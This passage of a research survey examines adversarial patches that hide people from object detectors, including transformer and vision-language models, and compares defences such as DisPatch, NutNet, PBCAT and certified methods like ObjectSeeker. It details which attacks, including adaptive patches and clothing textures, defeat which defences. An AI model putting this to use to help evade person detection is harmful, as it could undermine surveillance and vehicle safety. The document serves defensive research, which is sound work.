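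Some of these displacements may have little to do with the patch. If a patch hides a pedestrian and the detector also mistakes a signpost for a person, the image counts as a displacement, even if the detector would have made that mistake without the patch. Street scenes contain many such objects. InternVL3-2B's displacements are particularly doubtful, because it located only 27.6% of people (about 276) without any patch, and a model that unreliable will often put its box in the wrong place without an attack. It located 305 under the grey patch, so covering part of the person apparently helped.

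Liang and colleagues pasted the patches into the images digitally, and every patch came from an attacker with full access to the model, so the results are weak evidence about a printed shirt or an attack on an unknown model. They also chose vision-language models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, small enough to run on a vehicle or a camera, and larger models may behave differently.

### Are transformers harder to attack?

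Tests of patches on transformer-based detectors seem to conflict. In the 2025 benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, Deformable DETR did worst of eleven detectors. Without a defence, its AP for people was 4.56. The average was 30.74, and YOLOv7, the most robust, scored 65.14. But in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, the transformer YOLOS resisted patches better than YOLOv5 or Faster R-CNN. Lapid and colleagues also found a lightweight DETR the most robust of five detectors.

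The most important difference is probably access to the model. Zheng and colleagues made their patches with white-box attacks, while the other two tests used only the detectors' scores. Lovisotto and colleagues' experiments on image classifiers suggest that a search without gradients misses much of a transformer's vulnerability. With a small patch in the corner, such a search cut one vision transformer's accuracy from 85.0% to 49.8%, while their best gradient attack cut it to 0.1%. The gap was much smaller for ResNet50, a convolutional network, whose accuracy fell to 70.8% with the gradient-free search and 49.0% with the best gradient attack.

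Gradient-based attacks can make a transformer look more robust than it is. A patch can capture the transformer's attention by greatly raising one token's raw attention score, but the first small increases have very little effect. With 625 tokens all scored 0, raising one score to 1 increases that token's share of attention only from 0.16% to 0.43%. The gradient reflects only this small initial gain, so an optimiser that follows it mostly changes other things. Lovisotto and colleagues found that in DETR's inner layers, the gradient through the attention weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the content that the weights combine.

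With the largest patch, attacks using the standard loss left four versions of DETR with a mean AP (mAP) between 17.67 and 34.91. Adding a term that rewards attention to the patch lowered this to between 2.07 and 21.03. Testing with only the standard loss would have made all four versions look more robust than they are.

Results for RT-DETR, a faster relative of DETR, support the same conclusion. Bayer and colleagues found that patches optimised on most other detector designs worked better against RT-DETR than patches optimised on RT-DETR itself. Optimising on RT-DETR therefore missed more effective patterns, even with full access to the model.

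The attention attack doesn't work on every transformer. In Deformable DETR, each token reads from only a few points, often four, and chooses them according to its own features, so no single token can capture the attention of all the others. In *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches* (2023), Alam, Alouani and colleagues confirmed that the older attack did little to this detector, even with larger patches.

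They therefore attacked how the model chooses its points. In their collaborative attack, one patch redirects the points towards a second patch, whose pattern disrupts the detection. In a test on 40 images, patches covering less than 0.4% of the image cut AP to 0%. The same approach also worked on a system that combines seven camera views. Patches covering 0.1% of the total picture area reduced its detection accuracy to 0%. Some attacks succeeded with patches in only some of the views, because tokens from one camera can take in information from another. Extra cameras may therefore give less protection than expected.

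These were digital tests with white-box access. The published formulas add the pattern to the image but include no step for clipping the result to valid pixel values. If the team didn't clip the values, the patches could have the same flaw that Lee and Kolter found in DPatch, and printable patches would be weaker.

Zheng and colleagues' figure of 4.56 doesn't depend on any of this, since their patches target the detector's output and sit on the person. But it isn't a clean comparison of designs either, because the benchmark has only 94 of the 143 patches needed to pair each of its 13 methods with each of its 11 detectors. Some detectors therefore faced a different mix of methods, and a few weak naturalistic patches could raise a detector's average considerably. In Liang and colleagues' test, which used the same procedure for every model, RT-DETRv2's cASR of 61.9% was close to YOLO26s's 65.3%.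 The safest reading is that transformers have no general advantage against an attacker who knows the model, though they may be harder to attack from scores alone.

Attacks that faintly change the whole image have also been very effective against transformers, but a person can't wear such a change. Jayasundara and colleagues altered each pixel by at most 8 levels out of 255 and directly targeted the attention scores. This lowered DETR's mAP from 42.1 to 0.97, and that of DINO, a later model with deformable attention, from 56.8 to 1.44. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024) found that whole-image changes made for one version of DETR transferred well to other versions but poorly to Faster R-CNN. Both studies computed a separate change for each image, whereas a printed patch has to work with the same pattern in every frame.

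## Which defences restore the detection, and can any guarantee it?

Lowering the confidence threshold can bring back some hidden people, but it lets through more false alarms. Most defences therefore erase the patch before the detector processes the picture, rebuild the picture, or train the detector on patched pictures. A smaller group comes with a proof that no patch within stated limits can hide certain objects.

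### Finding the patch and erasing it

*Segment and Complete* (2021) describes SAC, a defence that finds the patch and removes it. A network called a segmenter produces a mask by labelling every pixel as patch or not patch. Its training includes attacks aimed at the segmenter itself. A second step then completes the mask, because pieces of the patch left outside it might still affect the detector.

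The completion step is guaranteed to remove the whole patch only if the segmenter's mask differs from the true mask by no more than a set number of pixels (the Hamming distance between them). Suppose the limit is 300 pixels and the patch covers 2,500. If the segmenter misses 200 of the patch's pixels and makes no other mistakes, the completed mask is certain to cover the patch, but the guarantee no longer applies if an attacker makes it miss 1,000.

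NAPGuard uses a detection model to find patches. According to Zheng and colleagues, its training includes a step meant to help it recognise patches that look like ordinary pictures. PAD relies on more general clues. According to *DISPATCH* (Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, 2025), PAD looks for regions that have little to do with their surroundings and differ from them in appearance. PAD locates these regions with the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose network for outlining objects.

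Erasing a suspected patch can cause new errors. PAD fills the area with black, and Ma and colleagues show examples in which Faster R-CNN and SSD detected the black area as an object. A defence may also erase part of the person it is meant to reveal.

### Rebuilding the picture

A network trained on ordinary photographs tends to reconstruct ordinary content better than an optimised pattern, so a defender can also use reconstruction to recognise a patch. NutNet divides the picture into blocks, passes them through an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it), and rejects the blocks that do not fit what the autoencoder learned from clean pictures. DIFFender uses a diffusion model to locate the patch and restore the area.

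Ma and colleagues' own defence, DisPatch, regenerates the whole picture before looking for the patch. It lays a checkerboard of 32 by 32 squares over the picture. A diffusion model fills in the white squares using the black ones as context, then the black squares using the white ones. DisPatch then combines the two sets of new squares into one picture.

DisPatch then measures how much each pixel changed. If a pixel's red, green and blue values go from (0.9, 0.1, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.4, 0.2), the distance between the two colours is √(0.16 + 0.09) = 0.5. DisPatch smooths these distances and uses a clustering algorithm to split the pixels into a group that changed little and a group that changed a lot. It replaces the pixels that changed a lot with their regenerated versions and keeps the rest of the original image.

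The algorithm always makes two groups, so DisPatch replaces some pixels even when there is no patch. This seems to do little harm, because the replacements usually look like what was there before. Ma and colleagues tested the method on INRIA with a patch on every person, using three attacks and three detectors. Jedi, another defence in the table, looks for areas with unusually dense detail and fills them in. The figures are mean average precision (mAP):

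| Defence | No patches | With patches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9 | 68.6 |
| SAC | 92.4 | 70.1 |
| NutNet | 94.3 | 81.2 |
| Jedi | 94.2 | 83.4 |
| PAD | 93.9 | 87.2 |
| DisPatch | 95.1 | 89.3 |

DisPatch even improves detection on clean pictures. Ma and colleagues suggest this is because the diffusion model and the detectors were all trained on COCO, so regenerating a picture makes it more like the detectors' training data. An operator whose camera produces pictures very unlike COCO's might not get that benefit.

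One of the three attacks used Hu and colleagues' clothing texture, but as a patch whose height was about a quarter of the diagonal of the person's bounding box. DisPatch's good results against this patch are therefore not evidence that the defence works against a full outfit.

Ma and colleagues filmed a person wearing a printed patch 12 inches across. Indoors, the patch hid the person from YOLOv3 in 99% of frames without a defence, 39% with PAD, 24% with NutNet and 20% with DisPatch. They counted the person as hidden if the best box scored 0.9 or less. That threshold is very high, and the undefended detector would probably have found the person more often at a more usual one.

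DisPatch takes 0.32 seconds per picture on an Nvidia A100, a powerful data-centre chip. Ma and colleagues recommend it for recorded footage and say the delay may be a problem for self-driving cars.

### Nine defences against the same patches

Developers usually test their own defence against attacks they have chosen. Zheng and colleagues' benchmark is more useful for comparison because it runs the defences on the same patches. It covers 11 defences, 13 attack methods and 11 detectors. Two of the defences are certified and went through a separate test. For the other nine, the table gives the mean AP for people and the lowest AP against any attack on any detector:

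| Defence | How it finds the patch | Mean AP | Lowest AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.74 | – |
| NutNet | Autoencoder | 76.53 | 55.79 |
| PAD | Contrast with surroundings | 76.12 | 40.99 |
| NAPGuard | Trained patch detector | 75.94 | 46.93 |
| LGS | Sharp changes between pixels | 71.58 | 29.55 |
| Ad-YOLO | Trained patch detector | 63.12 | 26.59 |
| SAC | Trained segmenter | 60.88 | 20.62 |
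| Jedi | Dense detail | 58.85 | 18.96 |
| Zmask | Unusually strong network features | 56.71 | 6.43 |
| DIFFender | Diffusion model | 56.23 | 11.98 |

The three best defences had almost the same mean, but NutNet's lowest result was about 9 points above NAPGuard's and 15 above PAD's. The lowest result matters to an operator who can't predict which patch someone will use. Eight of the nine defences had their lowest result on Deformable DETR, the detector that did worst without a defence, while PAD had its lowest on CenterNet.

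The leading defences also differ in speed. NutNet takes 71 milliseconds per picture, or about 14 pictures a second. PAD takes about 30 seconds per picture, during which a camera recording 25 frames a second would produce 750 new frames.

A defence can also make detection worse. Without one, YOLOv7 resisted the patches fairly well, with an AP of 65.14. NutNet lowered this slightly to 63.66 and DIFFender lowered it to 56.53, perhaps because they removed parts of people whom the detector would otherwise have found.

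The rankings depend on the test. Jedi ranked near the bottom in this benchmark but beat NutNet in Ma and colleagues' comparison. PAD did much worse on Zheng and colleagues' photographs of printed patches than in their digital tests, falling behind many other defences. Its masks show that it removed the patches but often wrongly masked people too.

### Why the best patch finder was not the best defence

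Some developers judge a defence by how accurately it locates patches. Zheng and colleagues measured this with intersection over union (IoU), comparing the pixels each defence marked with the pixels the patch covered. NAPGuard was by far the most accurate. NutNet was only average, yet attacks against it had the lowest success rate.

Failing to mark part of the patch and marking background both lower a defence's IoU, but they affect the detector differently. Suppose a patch covers 1,000 pixels. One defence marks 800 of them and nothing else, for an IoU of 0.8. Another marks all 1,000 along with 4,000 pixels of background, for an IoU of 0.2. The first leaves a fifth of the patch in the picture, which may be enough to hide the person. The second removes the whole patch, and the lost background does no harm if the person is still visible.

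SAC and PAD had similar IoU scores against T-SEA patches (21.22 and 23.88 out of 100), but SAC raised AP from 36.57 to 48.79, while PAD raised it to 73.55. SAC tends to make small masks that stay inside the patch, and PAD tends to make large ones that extend into the background. A large mask is safe only if it doesn't cover the person, and PAD's masks failed to meet that condition in the physical test.

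Similarly, the defences located large patches more accurately than small ones but restored fewer detections when the patch was large. One likely reason is that a larger patch covers more of the person, and removing the pattern doesn't bring back what was behind it.

### Why naturalistic patches escape

Naturalistic patches are weaker than unrestricted ones in this benchmark, but most defences hardly reduce their effect. The table gives the AP for people under two attacks with unrestricted patterns and two that imitate ordinary pictures:

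| Attack | No defence | SAC | NAPGuard | PAD | NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues | 33.89 | 52.37 | 74.36 | 68.36 | 72.32 |
| T-SEA | 36.57 | 48.79 | 79.21 | 73.55 | 68.03 |
| GAN patches | 73.48 | 73.47 | 81.26 | 83.15 | 80.50 |
| Diffusion patches | 71.23 | 71.42 | 74.01 | 84.59 | 81.32 |

SAC had almost no effect on detection under naturalistic patches. PAD and NutNet raised AP by 7 to 13 points, far less than against the other two attacks. The difference is partly because a detector that starts at an AP of 73 has less to recover. With SAC, the detectors still found people better under naturalistic patches than under unrestricted ones.

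Researchers had usually explained this by saying that an ordinary adversarial patch contains sharp, rapid changes between pixels that make it detectable, while a patch that looks like a picture of a dog does not. Zheng and colleagues found little difference in the amount of such detail between the two kinds of patch.

The unrestricted patches resembled one another on a standard measure of how much two sets of images differ, while the naturalistic patches were further from them. A defence that has learned what a typical patch looks like may therefore miss a patch from outside that group, however much fine detail the patch has.

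To test this, Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard on part of their dataset, which includes both kinds of patch. SAC's AP against diffusion patches rose from 68.50 to 76.48, and NAPGuard's rose from 71.37 to 85.71. The retrained defences also improved on two kinds of patch that were not in the new training data:

| Defence | Wu and colleagues' patches, before | After | Xu and colleagues' shirt pattern, before | After |
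|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 4.17 | 71.29 | 34.27 | 64.47 |
| Ad-YOLO | 18.29 | 22.36 | 8.19 | 37.53 |
| NAPGuard | 52.21 | 73.16 | 50.21 | 70.89 |

The average gain over all 21 combinations of defence and attack was 15.09 points. Without SAC's 67-point gain against Wu and colleagues' patches, the average is about 12.5. For the five attacks in the training data, the average gain was 9.6 points.

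The gains on unfamiliar patches are the best evidence that variety in training matters. But both unfamiliar attacks use unrestricted patterns, so the experiment doesn't test whether a retrained defence would recognise a new kind of naturalistic patch.

### When the attacker knows the defence

In all the benchmark results above, the attacker knew the detector but had not prepared for the defence. An adaptive attack is a harder test because it takes the defence into account during optimisation. For example, an attacker who learns that an operator uses SAC can target SAC's segmenter as well as the detector.

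Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks substantially weakened most of the defences. SAC was easy to bypass. LGS was vulnerable because it detects sharp changes between pixels, which a patch doesn't need. Jedi and Zmask were harder to evade because the traits they detect seem to help make a patch effective, and suppressing them weakened the patches. PAD remained fairly robust, and DIFFender was less affected than NutNet.

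The results for PAD and DIFFender may show only that this particular attack failed. Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's resistance to its complex segmentation model and DIFFender's to the randomness of diffusion, both of which make useful gradients hard to calculate. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner warned in a 2018 paper, which the benchmark cites, that obscured gradients can give defenders a false sense of security.

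DisPatch's adaptive test is encouraging but has a similar limitation, because it covers only one way of preparing for the defence. Ma and colleagues optimised patches to look much the same after regeneration. These patches escaped the mask more often but were much weaker. Without any defence, YOLOv3's mAP was at least 76.1 against them, compared with 49.8 against the original patches. With DisPatch, it stayed at about 90.

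Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, ran a broader comparison. They attacked Faster R-CNN together with each of ten defences, assuming that the attacker knew everything about both. Some of the results for people are in this table, where the patch is Thys and colleagues' design and the clothing texture is Hu and colleagues':

| Defence | AP, no patch | AP, adaptive patch | AP, adaptive clothing texture |
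|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 |
| Jedi | 92.3 | 64.4 | 2.3 |
| SAC | 96.2 | 57.1 | 0.3 |
| NAPGuard | 96.1 | 47.0 | 2.2 |
| LGS | 95.9 | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Defensive border | 69.1 | 19.3 | 2.2 |

Jedi did best against the patch. The last row shows Yu and colleagues' decorated border, which had partly reversed a patch's effect on YOLOv2. Here the detector performed worse with the border than with no defence, on both clean and patched pictures.

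SAC came second in this test, although Zheng and colleagues found it easy to bypass. The two groups used different detectors and each built its own adaptive attacks, and a weak attack makes any defence look strong. A defence's AP under an adaptive attack is best read as an upper bound, because a better attack might lower it.

None of the ten defences worked against the clothing texture, and the best left AP at 6.0. Defences that erase the patch could be expected to fail, because removing a pattern that covers most of a person's clothes also removes most of the person from the image.

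### Training the detector on patched pictures

Another approach is to leave the pattern in the picture and teach the detector to find people anyway. This is called adversarial training. Li and colleagues write it as one optimisation inside another:

minimise over θ: E [ max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here f is the detector, θ its weights, x a picture, y the list of real objects in it, δ the attacker's change, L the detector's error, and E the average over the training pictures. The inner step searches for the change that raises the error the most, and the outer step adjusts the weights to lower the error on the changed picture.

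In Li and colleagues' method, PBCAT, each object in a training picture has a 50% chance of getting a patch, placed at a random position inside the object's box. If the patch were always in the centre, the detector could learn to use it to locate the box.

PBCAT then divides the patch into an 8 by 8 grid, calculates how strongly each cell affects the detector's error, and keeps the 32 cells with the largest effect. It also adds faint noise to the whole picture, changing each pixel by at most 4 levels out of 255. One backward pass through the network supplies the gradients for updating the patch, the noise and the detector's weights, so the amount of computation stays close to that of ordinary training.

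The resulting Faster R-CNN had an AP of 77.6 under Thys and colleagues' patch, compared with 64.4 for the best of the ten other defences. Under the clothing texture, its AP was 60.2, compared with 30.5 for an earlier method that trains with faint noise alone. AP without an attack fell only from 96.2 to 95.4.

Training with patches alone was not enough. Under Thys and colleagues' patch, a detector trained with square patches and no noise had an AP of 35.4, slightly below the 37.3 of the detector without this training. Adding the noise raised the AP to 72.8, and choosing cells by their effect raised it to 77.6. Larger training patches did not solve the problem of clothing either. Li and colleagues suspect that larger patches destroy too much of the object for the detector to learn from.

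The gains varied between detectors. On FCOS, PBCAT raised AP from 53.9 to 58.0 under Thys and colleagues' patch and from 0 to 55.1 under the clothing texture. On DN-DETR, a transformer, it raised AP under the patch from 2.4 to 56.3, but AP under the clothing texture reached only 16.8. Li and colleagues also ran the trained Faster R-CNN on four videos of people in real patterned clothes, and it detected the people in most frames.

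After a detector is retrained, an attacker can optimise a new patch against it, and the defender can then retrain again. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* tested several rounds of this with YOLOv10. Later versions of the detector resisted patches better on average, but retraining never fully removed the effect of new ones. In the simplest experiment, with one new patch per round, AP was on average 0.10 lower than the 0.52 measured with grey patches of the same size.

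When each round of training used only the three newest patches, the detector got worse at handling the previous round's patches. Training on all the earlier patches as well prevented this. The study's detectors learned from a few patches at a time because optimising each one took about three and a half hours. A defender with more varied patches might do better.

### How covering half the picture yields a proof

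Tests against known attacks can't rule out a stronger attack. A certified defence comes with a proof that, for particular objects, no patch within stated limits can succeed. The proof holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) obtains such a proof by covering parts of the picture. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines, evenly spaced. Each line divides the picture into two parts, and ObjectSeeker makes two copies, each with a different part covered. It then runs an ordinary detector on these 120 copies and the original.

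Suppose a person in a 416 by 416 pixel picture stands between heights 100 and 350, counting from the top, and wears a patch between heights 150 and 190. One of the lines is at height 196. Covering everything above that line hides the patch and leaves 154 of the person's 250 pixels of height, mainly the legs. This copy is the same whatever the attacker prints on the patch, so if the detector finds the legs in it, no change to the patch's design can prevent that.

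ObjectSeeker doesn't need the patch's location, because it uses every masked copy of the image. Certifying an object means checking every position that a patch of a given size could occupy. For each position, some copy must mask the patch completely while leaving enough of the object visible for the detector to find it. If any position fails, the object is not certified.

The 120 copies would also produce many duplicate boxes. ObjectSeeker deletes a box found in a copy if a box from the original picture covers more than 60% of it. An attacker might try to exploit this by making the detector draw a false box that triggers the deletion but hardly touches the person. The proof therefore calculates how much of the object such a box must cover at the very least:

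guaranteed share = (0.6 × area of the copy's box − the part of that area outside the object) / area of the object

Suppose the object has an area of 100 and the detector finds a box of area 40 in a copy, with 4 of that outside the object. Any box that replaces this one must overlap at least 24 of the 40, so it is guaranteed to cover at least (24 − 4) / 100 = 20% of the object. If 30 of the 40 were outside, the result would be negative and there would be no guarantee, because the false box could lie entirely on the background. Finally, ObjectSeeker merges similar remaining boxes, which can only increase how much of the object they cover.

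### Finding the object or raising an alert

*DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021), an earlier certified defence, offers a weaker guarantee. It is proven, for certain objects, to either detect part of the object or raise an attack alert. It runs a second network alongside the ordinary detector and raises the alert if that network finds strong signs of an object where the detector reports nothing.

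The proof relies on the second network's small receptive field. Each feature depends on only 33 by 33 pixels, so a small patch can't affect most of them. For a 416 by 416 picture, the network produces a 48 by 48 grid of features, about 8 pixels apart. A patch 32 pixels wide can affect about (32 + 33 − 1) / 8 = 8 features in each direction, or 64 out of 2,304.

DetectorGuard also sets every negative class score to zero. Suppose the features on a dog contribute 50 points of evidence for an object, and 30 of those come from features that the patch can reach. An attacker can at most reduce the 30 to zero, which leaves 20. If the network needs only 15, it will still register an object. Without the limit at zero, the attacker could push one feature to −1,000 and cancel all the other evidence.

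The weakness of this design is false alerts. With YOLOv4 as the main detector, DetectorGuard raised false alerts on 4.0% of clean PASCAL VOC images and 1.6% of clean COCO images. At the VOC rate, a camera recording 90,000 frames an hour would produce 3,600 false alerts an hour, though many would come from the same scene. Xiang and Mittal suggest that a self-driving car could hand control to the driver after an alert, but an unattended camera has nobody to take over.

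Other systems raise alerts without a proof. In *Don't Lag, RAG*, Kazoom, Lapid and colleagues (2025) compare parts of a picture with a database of known patches, then show the closest matches to a vision-language model and ask whether the picture contains a patch. Their best model was right 98% of the time. An alert doesn't restore the missing box, and a 2% error rate could still be a problem where patches are rare. If one picture in 10,000 contained a patch and the system wrongly flagged 2% of the others, there would be about 200 false alerts for every real one.

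### How many objects are certified?

Xiang and colleagues calculated the share of objects in two datasets, PASCAL VOC and COCO, that each defence could certify. They assumed one square patch covering 1% of the image and used the same detector, YOLOR, for both defences. They set YOLOR to find 80% of the objects in PASCAL VOC and 60% in COCO without an attack, so neither defence could certify a larger share.

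| Position of the patch | VOC, DetectorGuard | VOC, ObjectSeeker | COCO, DetectorGuard | COCO, ObjectSeeker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 32.7% | 58.9% | 13.7% | 41.5% |
| Close to the object | 25.1% | 46.7% | 8.0% | 28.8% |
| On the object | 12.0% | 18.0% | 3.0% | 15.5% |

ObjectSeeker certifies many more objects, and its guarantee is stronger because it includes the correct class. But only the last row applies to someone wearing a patch, and there even ObjectSeeker leaves more than four out of five objects without a guarantee. A patch in the worst position on an object can cover the part the detector most needs, and it may cover a small object completely.

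The guarantee is also modest for certified objects, because a box counts in these figures if it covers any part of the object. When Xiang and colleagues required the box to cover more of the object, the proportion of objects certified against patches placed on them dropped considerably.

A limit of 1% of the picture is small for a patch on clothing. A patch that covers 15% of a person's bounding box reaches that limit when the box fills about 7% of the picture, which happens whenever someone is fairly near the camera. ObjectSeeker runs the same way for any patch size, but the share of objects it can certify against patches placed on them falls as the patches get larger.

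The proof also assumes a single patch. Covering two patches requires copies that each combine two masks, and 120 masks make more than 7,000 pairs. In a trial on 200 VOC pictures with two patches of 0.5% each, ObjectSeeker certified 51.7% of objects when the patches were far from the object and 5.1% when they were on it.

Even the single-patch version needs 121 runs of the detector per picture. Xiang and colleagues say that eight graphics processors and further optimisation could cut the delay to 40 milliseconds. Certification also requires the true position of each object. Researchers can therefore certify objects only in labelled test pictures, so an operator watching live video can't tell which people the guarantee covers.

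### Certified share and measured AP

Zheng and colleagues also tested the two certified defences against actual T-SEA patches. On YOLOv3 with one patch, AP was 32.20 without a defence, 69.16 with ObjectSeeker and 87.42 with NutNet. ObjectSeeker's 69.16 was measured against these patches and is not a certified guarantee that it will find 69% of people.

AP measures how well a defence did against the patches tested. The certified share is the percentage of objects proven safe from every patch within the limits, at every permitted position, including patches not yet invented. ObjectSeeker may well detect an object that it can't certify, since failing to prove an attack impossible doesn't mean that one exists. This is why its AP can be 69.16 when it certifies only 15% to 18% of objects against patches placed on them.

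NutNet restores more detections against these patches but guarantees none of them. An operator worried about patterns already available to download would probably do better with NutNet, which also needs much less computation. A certified defence makes more sense where an attacker might prepare for the particular system, provided that the defence's limits fit the situation. DetectorGuard's AP of 68.50 in the same test is harder to interpret because DetectorGuard responds to an attack with an alert instead of a box.

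ObjectSeeker's AP barely changed with two patches, falling from 69.16 to 68.91. Ma and colleagues found it much less effective with a patch on every person. On Faster R-CNN and DETR, mAP over three attacks averaged 70.4 without a defence and 49.7 with ObjectSeeker. ObjectSeeker's proof assumes a single patch, so it doesn't apply to these images.

But a broken assumption does not explain why ObjectSeeker did worse than no defence, with average recall falling from 65.5% to 38.1%. ObjectSeeker keeps all the boxes from the original picture and adds others, so it should not miss more people than the detector alone. The most likely explanation is that the test used a stricter confidence threshold or other settings that did not suit the method.

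Recent work on certified defences has concentrated on classifiers, which have only one label to protect. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, extend certified alerts to pictures that earlier methods could not certify, including some that the classifier mislabels even without an attack. *CertMask* (2025) reduces the computation needed for masking by choosing a set of masks that is certain to cover a patch in any position. It leaves video and patches of unknown size to future work, though both arise when cameras are used to detect people.
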